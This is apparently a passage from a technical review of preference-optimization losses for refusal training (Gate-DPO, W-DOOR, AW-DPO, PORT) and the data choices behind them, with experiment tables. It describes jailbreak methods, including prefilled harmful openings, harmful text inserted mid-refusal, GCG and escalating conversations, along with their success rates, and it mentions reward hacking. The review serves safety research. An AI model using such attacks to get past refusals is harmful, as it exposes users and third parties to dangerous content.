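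All four losses in the table almost stop lowering the probability of the rejected response early when that response is long. Their formulas use the log-probability of the whole response and have no β to slow the weight's decline. When the 200-token scam message has lost 4 nats, the average drop is 0.02 nats per token, so each token keeps about 98% of its original probability. The rejected weight in each loss is by then below 4% of its starting value, whereas DPO's weight at β = 0.1 would not fall that far until the message had lost about 40 nats. These losses may therefore teach the model to refuse while barely discouraging the scam message.

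DDRO can also fail in the other direction. Its rejected weight grows without limit as the harmful answer approaches twice its original probability, a gain of only 0.69 nats, and this might make training unstable. On Mistral-7B, uncalibrated DDRO averaged 16.53 on the benchmarks and scored zero on both maths tests, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the growing weight was the cause.

### Gating the push against unlikely responses

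Mouiche and Bahi argue that pushing down a rejected response does most harm once that response is already unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's change by a gate between 0 and 1:

margin = β × (a − gate × b)

gate = σ(50 × (s − τ))

Here s measures how probable the rejected response currently is, and τ sets where the gate starts to close. One version sets s to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.10. The other uses their tenth percentile, with τ = 0.005, so a few very unlikely tokens can close the gate. The gradient computation treats the gate as a constant.

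The gate makes the ratio of the weights 1/gate. It also keeps the margin and the saturation smaller, so the chosen weight stays higher for longer. On Pythia-410M, DPO's average weight on held-out dialogues fell by 43.5% early in training, and gating reduced the fall to about 25%.

The table shows changes in average log-probability for that model after training on the HH dialogues. The unrelated responses include scrambled sentences and text from other prompts. IPO and Cal-DPO serve as comparisons without a gate. Cal-DPO adds a target for each response's change in log-probability.

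| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, mean | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Gating stopped the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling in all eight combinations of model and dataset. But Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate, and every method that protected the chosen responses also suppressed the rejected ones much less than DPO did. That could be a real problem if the rejected responses are harmful. In LLaMA-7B, the tenth-percentile gate left the rejected responses slightly more likely than before. Mouiche and Bahi explain this as spillover from the push on the chosen response, which the upper edge of the band predicts when the gate closes too far.

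The gate may also close too late to help with a clear refusal pair. If the scam message starts at −1 nat per token and loses 40 nats, its geometric mean token probability falls from 0.37 to 0.30. The first version's gate is then still almost fully open, but DPO's weight at β = 0.1 has fallen below 4% of its starting value. The gate would not be half closed until the message had lost about 260 nats. The tenth-percentile version could close sooner if the message contained enough unlikely tokens.

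### Sharpness-aware training

Another remedy changes where training computes the gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours solutions where small parameter changes do not raise the loss much. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, limit the initial move to the output layer, which adds 2–3% to training time instead of nearly doubling it.

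Their analysis starts from the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token's probability mostly raises that of the most likely token. They show that the push grows fastest in directions where token probabilities are most sensitive to changes in the scores, and the sharpness-aware correction weakens it there.

The earlier example with four opening tokens shows the effect. Training pushes down "Absolutely" with a step of size 1, and the last column adds a correction of strength 1.

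| First token | Before | Ordinary step | Corrected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| Here | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.161 |
| I (opens the refusal) | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| Absolutely (rejected) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The correction reduces squeezing, so "Sure" gains 7 percentage points instead of 10, but the refusal still loses probability. The analysis also holds the hidden vector fixed, so it does not cover the displacement that similar responses cause by moving that vector.

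When Luo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on summaries, the method raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident response from becoming more likely. It also raised Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 19.0% to 23.1%. On the HH dialogues, however, the largest first move they tried gave a lower win rate against the starting model than plain DPO did, 65.5% compared with 70.5%.

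### Probability outside the pair

The disentanglement band covers only the two responses in the data. Suppose training changes a model's answers to the PIN request as follows:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The listed refusal | 1% | 2% |
| Other refusals | 60% | 40% |
| The listed scam message | 1% | 0.5% |
| Other scam messages | 38% | 57.5% |

The listed refusal has gained probability and the listed scam has lost it, so the pair meets the band's condition, but the model now refuses 42% of the time, down from 61%. Refusal rates can also rise while the chosen refusals lose probability, as they did in the SORRY-Bench experiment after training on the least similar pairs.

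The band also applies to only one pair at one training step. The gradients change after every step, and updates from other pairs can lower a refusal's probability even if its own pair is inside the band. A mixed safety dataset makes reward calibration harder, because its running average combines pairs that need different ratios. Suppose N is 3 for refusal pairs, which have long rejected responses, and 1/3 for pairs that discourage over-refusal, which have long chosen ones. With equal numbers of each, the logarithmic average gives a target ratio of 1. At a cosine of 0.8, the two bands run from 2.4 to 3.75 and from 0.27 to 0.42, so the target is outside both. Chen and colleagues also clip the ratio using the current cosine, but they centre the permitted range on the same running average.

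### Evidence on refusal

Chen and colleagues tested reward calibration, including for CPO, DIL and DDRO, on general benchmarks and chat but not on refusal. Mouiche and Bahi compared Gate-DPO's answers with those of ungated methods on only 30 general prompts and left the balance between safety and helpfulness to future work. An SFT term did prevent the drop in refusal rates in the SORRY-Bench experiment, though filtering the data worked better.

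Luo and colleagues repeated that experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. They also tried their method after using CHES similarity scores to filter out half of the pairs.

| Training | Refusal rate, training prompts | Refusal rate, test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO, sharpness-aware | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO, filtered pairs | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO, filtered pairs, sharpness-aware | 93.2% | 87.7% |

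The test set has about 65 prompts, so the sharpness-aware method added only about three refusals to plain DPO's 46. It also had little damage to prevent, because the model lost only 3.5 percentage points on the training prompts under DPO, compared with about 26 in the original experiment, which used a learning rate five times as high. The gain on filtered pairs was larger, from about 51 refusals to 57. These figures cover only harmful requests, so some of the improvement could have come with more refusals of harmless ones.

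## The view that the weight should fall on particular tokens

The losses described so far give every token in a response the same weight. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is also a sum:

gradient of log π(refusal) = gradient for "I" + gradient for "can't" + gradient for each later token

These tokens differ greatly in importance. A model that has begun its answer to the PIN request with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse, and one that has written the opening of the scam message will usually finish it. Separate token weights let a developer concentrate training on the choice between those openings. Unlike a single weight for the pair, they can also change the direction of the update, because they change each token's share of the sum.

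### Safety training that changes mainly the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training takes a shortcut by changing little more than the first few tokens of a response. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then wrote the start of a refusal and had base models, which have no safety training, continue it. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

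| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

Pre-training had already taught these models how a refusal continues, so making the opening more likely is enough to make them look safe.

Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base versions at each position of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed much more at the first few positions than later. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and changed its predictions for the first tokens most.

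They trace the shortcut to the training data. People who write example refusals do not start them with harmful text. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn it a penalty.

DPO lowers the probability of the harmful text at every position in the rejected response. But when that response is long, a small drop in each token's probability is enough to saturate the loss on the pair. Making the next harmful token less likely also does not teach the model to switch to a refusal at that point. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while SFT on refusals that follow harmful openings had a more even effect across positions.

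Later work suggests that models can detect harm deep into a response without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's hidden states signal harm more clearly as a harmful response gets longer. The signal is easy to read only when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

Developers can also extend safety training past the first few tokens without weighting tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tested a staged curriculum for DPO and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response. At positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before committing to a decision, which spreads the changes over the assessment instead of the first few tokens.

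### Do later tokens receive almost no gradient?

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow safety training to gradients that concentrate on early tokens and shrink on later ones. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions where a response's harmfulness is decided and vanishes after them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, make a related argument for SFT and DPO.

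The main assumption is that the base model becomes nearly certain of each next token once a response is under way, whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. For any small number ε, there is a position after which the model gives every token in the training response a probability above 1 − ε. These tokens contribute very little gradient, so training mainly changes the probabilities of the tokens before that position.

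Lyu and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the gradient from later positions. Apart from a constant for how strongly the parameters affect the scores, the limit is

√(2ε)/(1 − ε) × number of later positions

The limit shrinks to zero as the model approaches certainty. It holds for SFT and for the first step of DPO, where every pair has a weight of 0.5. Another theorem extends the result to many steps if the gradients stay bounded and the learning rate is small enough. The permitted learning rate falls in proportion to the number of steps, so the theorem covers only training in which the parameters' total movement stays within a limit.

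The assumption is also much stronger than the measurements support. On 256 harmful instructions, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues call this a soft version of their assumption, since many wordings can continue the same answer. But at ε = 0.5, the formula's limit on the gradient is 2 per token, which is above the largest possible value on the same scale (about 1.4), so the limit rules out nothing at the measured probabilities.

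Cross-entropy raises a target token's score with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the first token of a 20-token refusal has a probability of 1% and the other 19 each have probability q, the gradient is 0.99 on the first token's score and 1 − q on each of the others.

| Probability of each later token | Push on the first token | Total push on the other 19 | First token's share |
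|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.9 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 9.5 | 9% |

If the later tokens are nearly certain, training concentrates on the opening even without token weights. At the measured probabilities, however, most of the gradient falls on later tokens, so a developer who wants to emphasise the opening needs token weights. Each token's share of the gradient is only a rough guide, because the gradients from different tokens can reinforce or cancel each other in the model's parameters.

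Lyu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory, that a model tends to continue whatever it has started. They placed a short piece of harmful text partway through a refusal and had the model continue from there. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B went on to give harmful answers more than 75% of the time.

They then trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with cross-entropy on refusals and ordinary instructions. One model learned plain refusals, one learned to refuse after a harmful opening, and one learned to refuse after harmful text in the middle of a refusal. For the last model, they tried 32 insertion points per example and used the one that most favoured a harmful continuation. The table gives attack success rates for harmful text of 25 and 100 tokens.

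| Training | Mid-refusal, 25 tokens | Mid-refusal, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after mid-refusal text | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Each of the last two models did best, or about as well as the other, on the attack that matched its training, but the advantage did not always carry over. On Gemma-2-9B, the model trained on mid-refusal text was more vulnerable to 25-token harmful openings than the model trained on such openings (13.8% against 7.1%).

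None of these runs used DPO, so they do not test that part of the theory. But they show that ordinary cross-entropy can teach a model to refuse late in a response if the training data contains refusals there. Missing data is therefore a plausible cause of shallow safety training, whether or not the gradients at later positions are small.

### How W-DOOR weights refusal tokens

Zhao and colleagues extended their DOOR loss with token weights and called the result W-DOOR. It keeps DOOR's separate term against the harmful answer, but multiplies the cross-entropy on each refusal token by

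token weight = (probability under a safety-tuned model ÷ probability under the reference model)^(1/τ)

The safety-tuned model, which can be one trained with DPO, stands in for an ideal safe model. A token gets extra weight if safety tuning has made it more probable, which should emphasize words such as "cannot" that turn a harmful opening into a refusal.

The constant τ controls how much the weights vary. Zhao and colleagues used τ = 5, which keeps the differences small. If safety tuning raises a token's probability from 1% to 32%, its weight is 32^(1/5) = 2. A rise from 1% to 100% gives a weight of only 2.5. As in DOOR, the weights on the refusal do not depend on the margin.

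The table compares the two losses on Llama-3-8B.

| Test | DOOR | W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies start of answer | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| GCG | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| AutoDAN | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Escalating conversation | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 40.7% | 44.0% |

The token weights helped most when the attacker supplied the start of the answer, so that the model had to switch to a refusal partway through. They made no difference against GCG. On the 94 escalating conversations, they reduced the number of successful attacks by only four. Gemma-2-2B improved more on those conversations, from 52.5% to 34.7%, but became slightly more vulnerable to AutoDAN.

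The safety gain came with more over-refusal. On 350 harmless prompts, W-DOOR refused about a dozen more than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the randomly cut "harmful" openings in the training data were in fact harmless, so the model learned to switch to a refusal after innocent text. Extra weight on the switching words would reinforce that mistake.

They also think W-DOOR works partly by giving less weight to unimportant tokens in refusals. A refusal of the PIN request may mention the grandmother and the bank, as the scam message does. Training that makes those words more likely in the refusal can interfere with training that makes them less likely in the scam. W-DOOR suppressed harmful text more at later positions, which fits this explanation.

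Other researchers have used a similar comparison to protect refusals after safety training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks tokens by how much their probabilities differ between a safety-trained model and its base version. It treats the top 50 as safety tokens and constrains them during later fine-tuning.

### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

When a model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer, the reasoning may be safe and the answer harmful, or the reverse. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, fine-tuned models to reason about requests this way and then examined their failures. In about 15% of the failures, safe reasoning led to a harmful answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one.

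Their method, AW-DPO, asks a judge model to score the harmfulness of each part. Let r be the difference in harm between the chosen and rejected reasoning, and a the difference between the two final answers. The weights are

reasoning weight = r/(r + a)

answer weight = a/(r + a)

If the chosen reasoning scores 1 point lower for harm and the chosen answer 3 points lower, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The method computes a separate DPO loss for each part and adds them using these weights. Each part therefore has its own margin, so a wide gap between two long reasoning traces no longer stops training on the final answers.

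The formula gives odd results in the mixed cases that motivated it. Suppose the chosen reasoning is 1 point more harmful than the rejected reasoning, but the chosen answer is 3 points less harmful. The weights are then −0.5 and 1.5. The negative weight sensibly reverses the preference between the reasoning traces, but it also flips the sign of the loss, so the reversed push gets stronger as training succeeds and never saturates. If the two differences nearly cancel, both weights become very large in magnitude.

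The table gives average attack success rates across 20 kinds of attack. Reasoning SFT is the fine-tuning stage before AW-DPO.

| Model | Reasoning SFT | DPO | AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.57% | 9.11% | 3.41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.60% | 1.04% | 0.58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.42% | 1.00% | 0.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.57% | 3.78% | 0.91% |

The two larger gains over DPO came mostly from harmful requests in other languages. Attack success on those requests fell from 26.4% to 4.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 13.4% to 1.7% for Mistral-7B. On undisguised harmful requests, Llama-2-7B did slightly worse, with attack success of 8.4% under AW-DPO and 6.6% under DPO.

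It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the weights. Hu and colleagues list their DPO baseline as DPO after ordinary safety fine-tuning, so some of AW-DPO's advantage in the table may come from training on reasoning. In a separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with the same preference data, AW-DPO still did better than DPO. The effect on general ability is also unclear, because the reported DPO scores for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B are identical, which suggests a copying error.

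### Token weights against label noise

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use token weights to deal with wrong labels. They argue that many tokens are harmless even in a mislabelled pair, so reducing the weight of the whole pair is too crude. They also object to methods that take token weights from a reward model, because the reward model's mistakes carry over into training.

Their method gets its weights from the model in training. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by probability, from 0 for the least likely to 1 for the most likely. It then compares the chosen and rejected tokens at each position t and gives both the weight

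w_t = 1.5 × e^(−0.3 × (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

Zhu and colleagues treat a rejected token that is more likely than the chosen one as a sign of a wrong label, so the weight is lower there. Under their theory, weights should be lower where a wrong label is likely and the gradient is also large. The difference in ranks is easy to compute, but its correlation with the quantity it replaces is only 0.45.

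They trained Llama-2-7B on the harmlessness part of the HH dialogues with some of the labels flipped, then used it to generate responses to 100 safety prompts. The table gives the share of responses that an automated classifier labeled safe. The third column is the best result from the other methods they compared.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 54% | 56% |
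| 30% | 42% | 53% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 48% | 53% |

PORT clearly beat DPO, but its lead over the best alternative was only two to five responses out of 100. The classifier could also count a response as harmless when it wasn't a refusal. For example, when a user asked how to push a sister into a river, the PORT-trained model replied with a rambling account of Mother's Day, and this was classified as harmless.

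The token weights vary little. With these settings they lie between 1.11 and 2.02, and a position where both tokens have the same rank gets 1.5. PORT therefore also multiplies the margin by about 1.5 on average, much as raising β from 0.1 to 0.15 would. In a search over settings on held-out data, changing the overall multiplier affected the margin more than changing how strongly the weights depended on rank. A run with the same multiplier but equal token weights would show how much the differences in weight contribute.

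For clear refusal pairs, PORT can also reduce the weight in the wrong place. Suppose the model tends to comply with the PIN request, so the refusal's first token has a rank of 0.1 and the scam message's first token has a rank of 0.8. That position gets a weight of 1.22, below the neutral value of 1.5, although it is where the model most needs to change. Bell-shaped weights can likewise reduce the weight of whole pairs where the model most needs to change. After the opening, matching tokens by position means little for a refusal and a scam message, and most of the scam message has no refusal token to match.

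### Borrowed errors and surface cues

W-DOOR's weights are only as good as the safety-tuned model they come from. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are noisy. When the training examples had no harmful opening, most of the weight did not fall on meaningful refusal words. In their experiments, DPO made refusals after harmful openings less likely. If the weights come from a DPO-trained model, many refusal tokens will therefore get weights below 1 after harmful openings, where training needs them most. AW-DPO similarly depends on its judge.

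The exact weights may not matter much. Zhao and colleagues tried different values of τ, a different formula, and a jailbroken model in place of the reference model, and attack success barely changed. This makes the method less fragile, but it leaves open whether the method helps because it chooses the right tokens. Researchers could check by shuffling the weights among the tokens of each refusal and training again. If the improvement remained, the choice of tokens could not explain it.

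A deeper worry is that extra weight on words like "cannot" teaches a model when to produce certain phrases without improving its judgement of what is harmful. Hu and colleagues argue that existing refusals already depend on surface cues. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, and these could tell safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly, even in early layers. When they disabled the parts of the early layers most useful for telling true answers from false ones, the classifiers' accuracy on truth fell to about chance, but their accuracy on safety stayed close to 100%.

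The experiment shows that the two abilities are partly separate, but it is weaker evidence that refusals are superficial. Accuracy on true and false answers started at only a little over 60%, so it had little room to fall. Recognising a harmful request may also require less reasoning than checking a factual claim.

Lyu and colleagues' mid-refusal attack is more direct evidence against relying on refusal words, because the models gave harmful answers even after writing those words. W-DOOR also trains the model to refuse after harmful text has begun, but that text always comes at the start of the response. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat still gave harmful answers to 18–34% of mid-refusal attacks after SFT on such examples.

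## Do clear or close pairs teach refusal better?

Two sets of safety experiments seem to conflict. In one, refusals increased after researchers removed the pairs with the most similar responses. In the other, training on pairs that were very easy to tell apart produced some of the least safe models. In theory, likelihood displacement is a reason to prefer clear refusal pairs, but saturation could make models stop learning from them too soon.

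### Keeping only the most distinct pairs

DPO more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate when Razin and colleagues trained it on pairs of its own responses, most of which contained two refusals. To prevent this, they ranked the pairs by a length-normalized version of their CHES similarity score. If h₊ and h₋ are the average hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected responses,

normalized CHES = h₊ · h₋ − h₊ · h₊

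They then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, or about 18 pairs. Refusal rates rose instead of falling.

Same-type pairs score high because their average vectors are similar, which makes the two products nearly cancel. If both vectors have length 10 and the cosine between them is 0.98, the score is −2. If the cosine is 0.7, as it might be for a refusal and a harmful answer, the score is −30. Llama's refusals are especially alike. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that half of its responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Two harmful answers to one request also resemble each other, since they cover the same subject.

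Razin and colleagues compared filtering with adding an SFT term to the loss and with using the human-labelled pairs from other models, which they call "gold" pairs. The table shows the change in the chosen responses' average log-probability, in nats.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not collapse |
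| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not collapse |

The SFT term made the listed responses much more probable, yet it increased refusals less than filtering did. One likely reason is that same-type pairs stay in the data. When both responses in a pair comply, the chosen one is a harmful answer, and the SFT term trains the model to produce it.

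Filtering also helped when the researchers used IPO, and keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%. When they kept more than 15%, refusals fell again. The cutoff probably depends on the training settings, because Luo and colleagues kept half of the pairs, used a much lower learning rate, and still saw refusals rise. A smaller dataset also means less training on harmful pairs of any kind. Training on a random 5% would show how much of the benefit came from this reduction alone.

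### When other models write the chosen responses

The gold pairs worked even though the responses came from other models. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that such responses can also do great damage. They fine-tuned six open models on general and safety examples, then ran DPO on different sets of pairs for the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o scored each model's answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

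The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Own" means the model being trained wrote the response. In the rows with a best and a worst response, a reward model ranked the candidates.

| Chosen / rejected | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B v0.1 | Mistral-7B v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen / own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
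| GPT-4o / own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger open model / own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Best / worst from 6 models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Best / worst from 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Dataset's chosen / dataset's rejected | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best own / worst own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

Pairs of the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success on all six models. They had the same advantage when the prompts came from Anthropic's HH dialogues. When Wang and colleagues trained on general chat prompts instead, the source of the pairs made almost no difference to scores on five general benchmarks.

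When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. With the model's own pairs, the loss fell slowly. DPO weights each pair's gradient by 1 − e^(−loss), so a pair with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01, down from 0.5 at the start. Training on the GPT-4o pairs had therefore nearly stopped, which is consistent with the saturation argument.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking, in which the model reduces the loss without learning what the developers intended. It may have just learned to write more like GPT-4o. Small changes in style, adding up over hundreds of tokens, can widen the margin enough to saturate the loss, whether or not the model has become safer.

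Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, as a measure of how obvious the difference was. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped in the model's own pairs. Across models and datasets, attack success was lowest at moderate separability. They suggest that very separable pairs offer a shortcut, and that pairs with very low separability give too weak or inconsistent a signal about safety.

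They did not identify the shortcut. Starting from a model with 51% attack success, they matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, which gave 49%. Removing stray symbols and speaker labels gave 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt gave 53%. These results count against simple explanations based on length or formatting, though several cues could work together.

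### Source or label?

Labelling errors could explain much of the damage. In the first three rows of the table, the label depended only on the source of the response. The models had already been safety fine-tuned, so some of their own responses were presumably refusals, which DPO then trained them to avoid. If GPT-4o also refused, the pair contained two refusals in different styles. A dataset can therefore be easy to separate and still contain many same-type pairs, though it is unclear how many these datasets contained.

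In the two rows that use the dataset's chosen responses, replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the model's own raised mean attack success from 25.7% to 56.5%. The source of the chosen responses cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both rows. But the replacement changed two things at once. A response's source now predicted whether it was chosen or rejected, and people had not judged the new rejected responses to be worse.

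When a reward model ranked responses from several models, mean attack success was 22–28%, much closer to the 14.3% for the model's own pairs. Checking which response is better may therefore matter more than using a single source. The model's own pairs still did better, possibly because lowering the probability of a response the model often writes has fewer side effects, as Ren and Sutherland's account of squeezing suggests.

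The ranking also changes when refusal is measured specifically. Wang and colleagues' second measure counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase. The average attack success rate was 54.2% with the model's own pairs and 36.3% with pairs made from the best and worst responses of 11 models. The 11-model pairs did at least as well on every model. Self-generated pairs produced the fewest severely harmful answers, but not the most recognisable refusals. Some of their answers may have been safe without using a standard refusal phrase.

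### Pairs that differ only in refusing

One way to reconcile the results is that the two responses in a pair should differ in whether they refuse, but not in style or source. The pairs that Razin and colleagues kept fit this description. The model wrote both responses, and the lowest-scoring pairs mostly had one refusal and one harmful answer. The responses in the gold pairs came from various writers, but people assigned the labels, so the writer probably did little to predict which response was chosen. That suggests a looser rule, in which sources may differ as long as they do not predict the label.

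*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* provides a partial test. The researchers built their pairs from 50 responses per prompt, all sampled from the model being trained. They compared DPO on these pairs with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF's own pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The table shows the share of harmful answers, first after DPO and then after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

| Model | Dataset pairs, after DPO | Own pairs, after DPO | Dataset pairs, after further tuning | Own pairs, after further tuning |
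|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

Self-generated pairs made Alpaca and Vicuna safer but changed Mistral's safety little. Alpaca-7B also wrote both responses in each of the dataset's pairs, so the comparison does not test the effect of pairing responses from different sources. The Alpaca model's gain is hard to attribute to source because both sets of pairs came from Alpaca models. Choosing the best and worst of 50 responses may have made the contrast in safety clearer.

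The same researchers found more direct evidence that an update can mostly reflect a response's wording. They measured the size of the cross-entropy gradient in Llama-3-8B's output layer on four harmful prompts. It was 58.6 when the target response was a fixed refusal, 54.4 when it was an arbitrary fixed string, and 7.3 when it was a safe response written for each prompt. In a separate training run, the model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. Stock refusals can therefore produce large updates that mostly teach a particular string. These tests used supervised training, so whether the same happens in DPO is conjecture.

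Taking both responses in a pair from similar models is not enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues took their pairs from an aligned model and a jailbroken copy of it, but DPO still protected Llama-3-8B much less than SFT did when an attacker supplied the start of an answer.

Separability is also a poor guide to whether refusal pairs are good. If every chosen response begins with "I can't" and every rejected one complies, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly, even if the same model wrote both. The model can then reduce the loss by refusing everything. Adding harmless requests, with a helpful answer chosen and a refusal rejected, removes this shortcut because "I can't" then appears in rejected responses too.

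Developers already use parts of this approach. For harmful prompts, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese models, takes refusals from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and harmful answers from a copy of that model altered not to refuse. For its other prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model writes the chosen responses and a 7-billion-parameter model writes the rejected ones, so which model wrote a response predicts its label. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes safety data for reward models in which five open models generate both chosen and rejected candidates. The developers filter the candidates for safety and draw a pair at random. They also include harmless requests for which the rejected response is an over-refusal. Neither paper isolates the effect of these choices on refusal.

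### Are easy pairs better than hard ones?

A clear refusal pair is not always easy, because a model may fail to learn it. Researchers who study difficulty therefore examine the related question of whether training should concentrate on pairs the model ranks correctly or on those it gets wrong.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for dropping the hardest pairs. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half, so a pair counted as hard if training on other pairs did not help the model rank it. Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

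Wrong labels did not seem to explain the gain. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, performance still dropped. This rules out nearly all of those labels being wrong, but a substantial minority could have been. Gao and colleagues think that hard pairs exceed a model's capacity. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, which supports this explanation.

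These were chat experiments, and the method could be risky for refusal. A pair about a rare kind of harm may look hard simply because few other pairs are relevant to that harm. Removing the pair would leave the harm out of the training data.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, keep all the pairs but shift weight towards those the model already ranks correctly. They start from an earlier finding that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model ranks wrongly, despite giving them the most weight. With p = σ(m), their loss and its weight are

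FocalPO loss = −p^γ × log p

FocalPO weight = p^γ × (1 − p) × (1 + γ log p)

They set γ to 0.05. For comparison, they tried the loss −(1 − p) × log p, which gives more weight to incorrectly ranked pairs. The table gives each weight relative to its value at a margin of zero.

| Loss | m = −4 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| FocalPO | 1.38 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
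| Favouring incorrect pairs | 2.45 | 2.36 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

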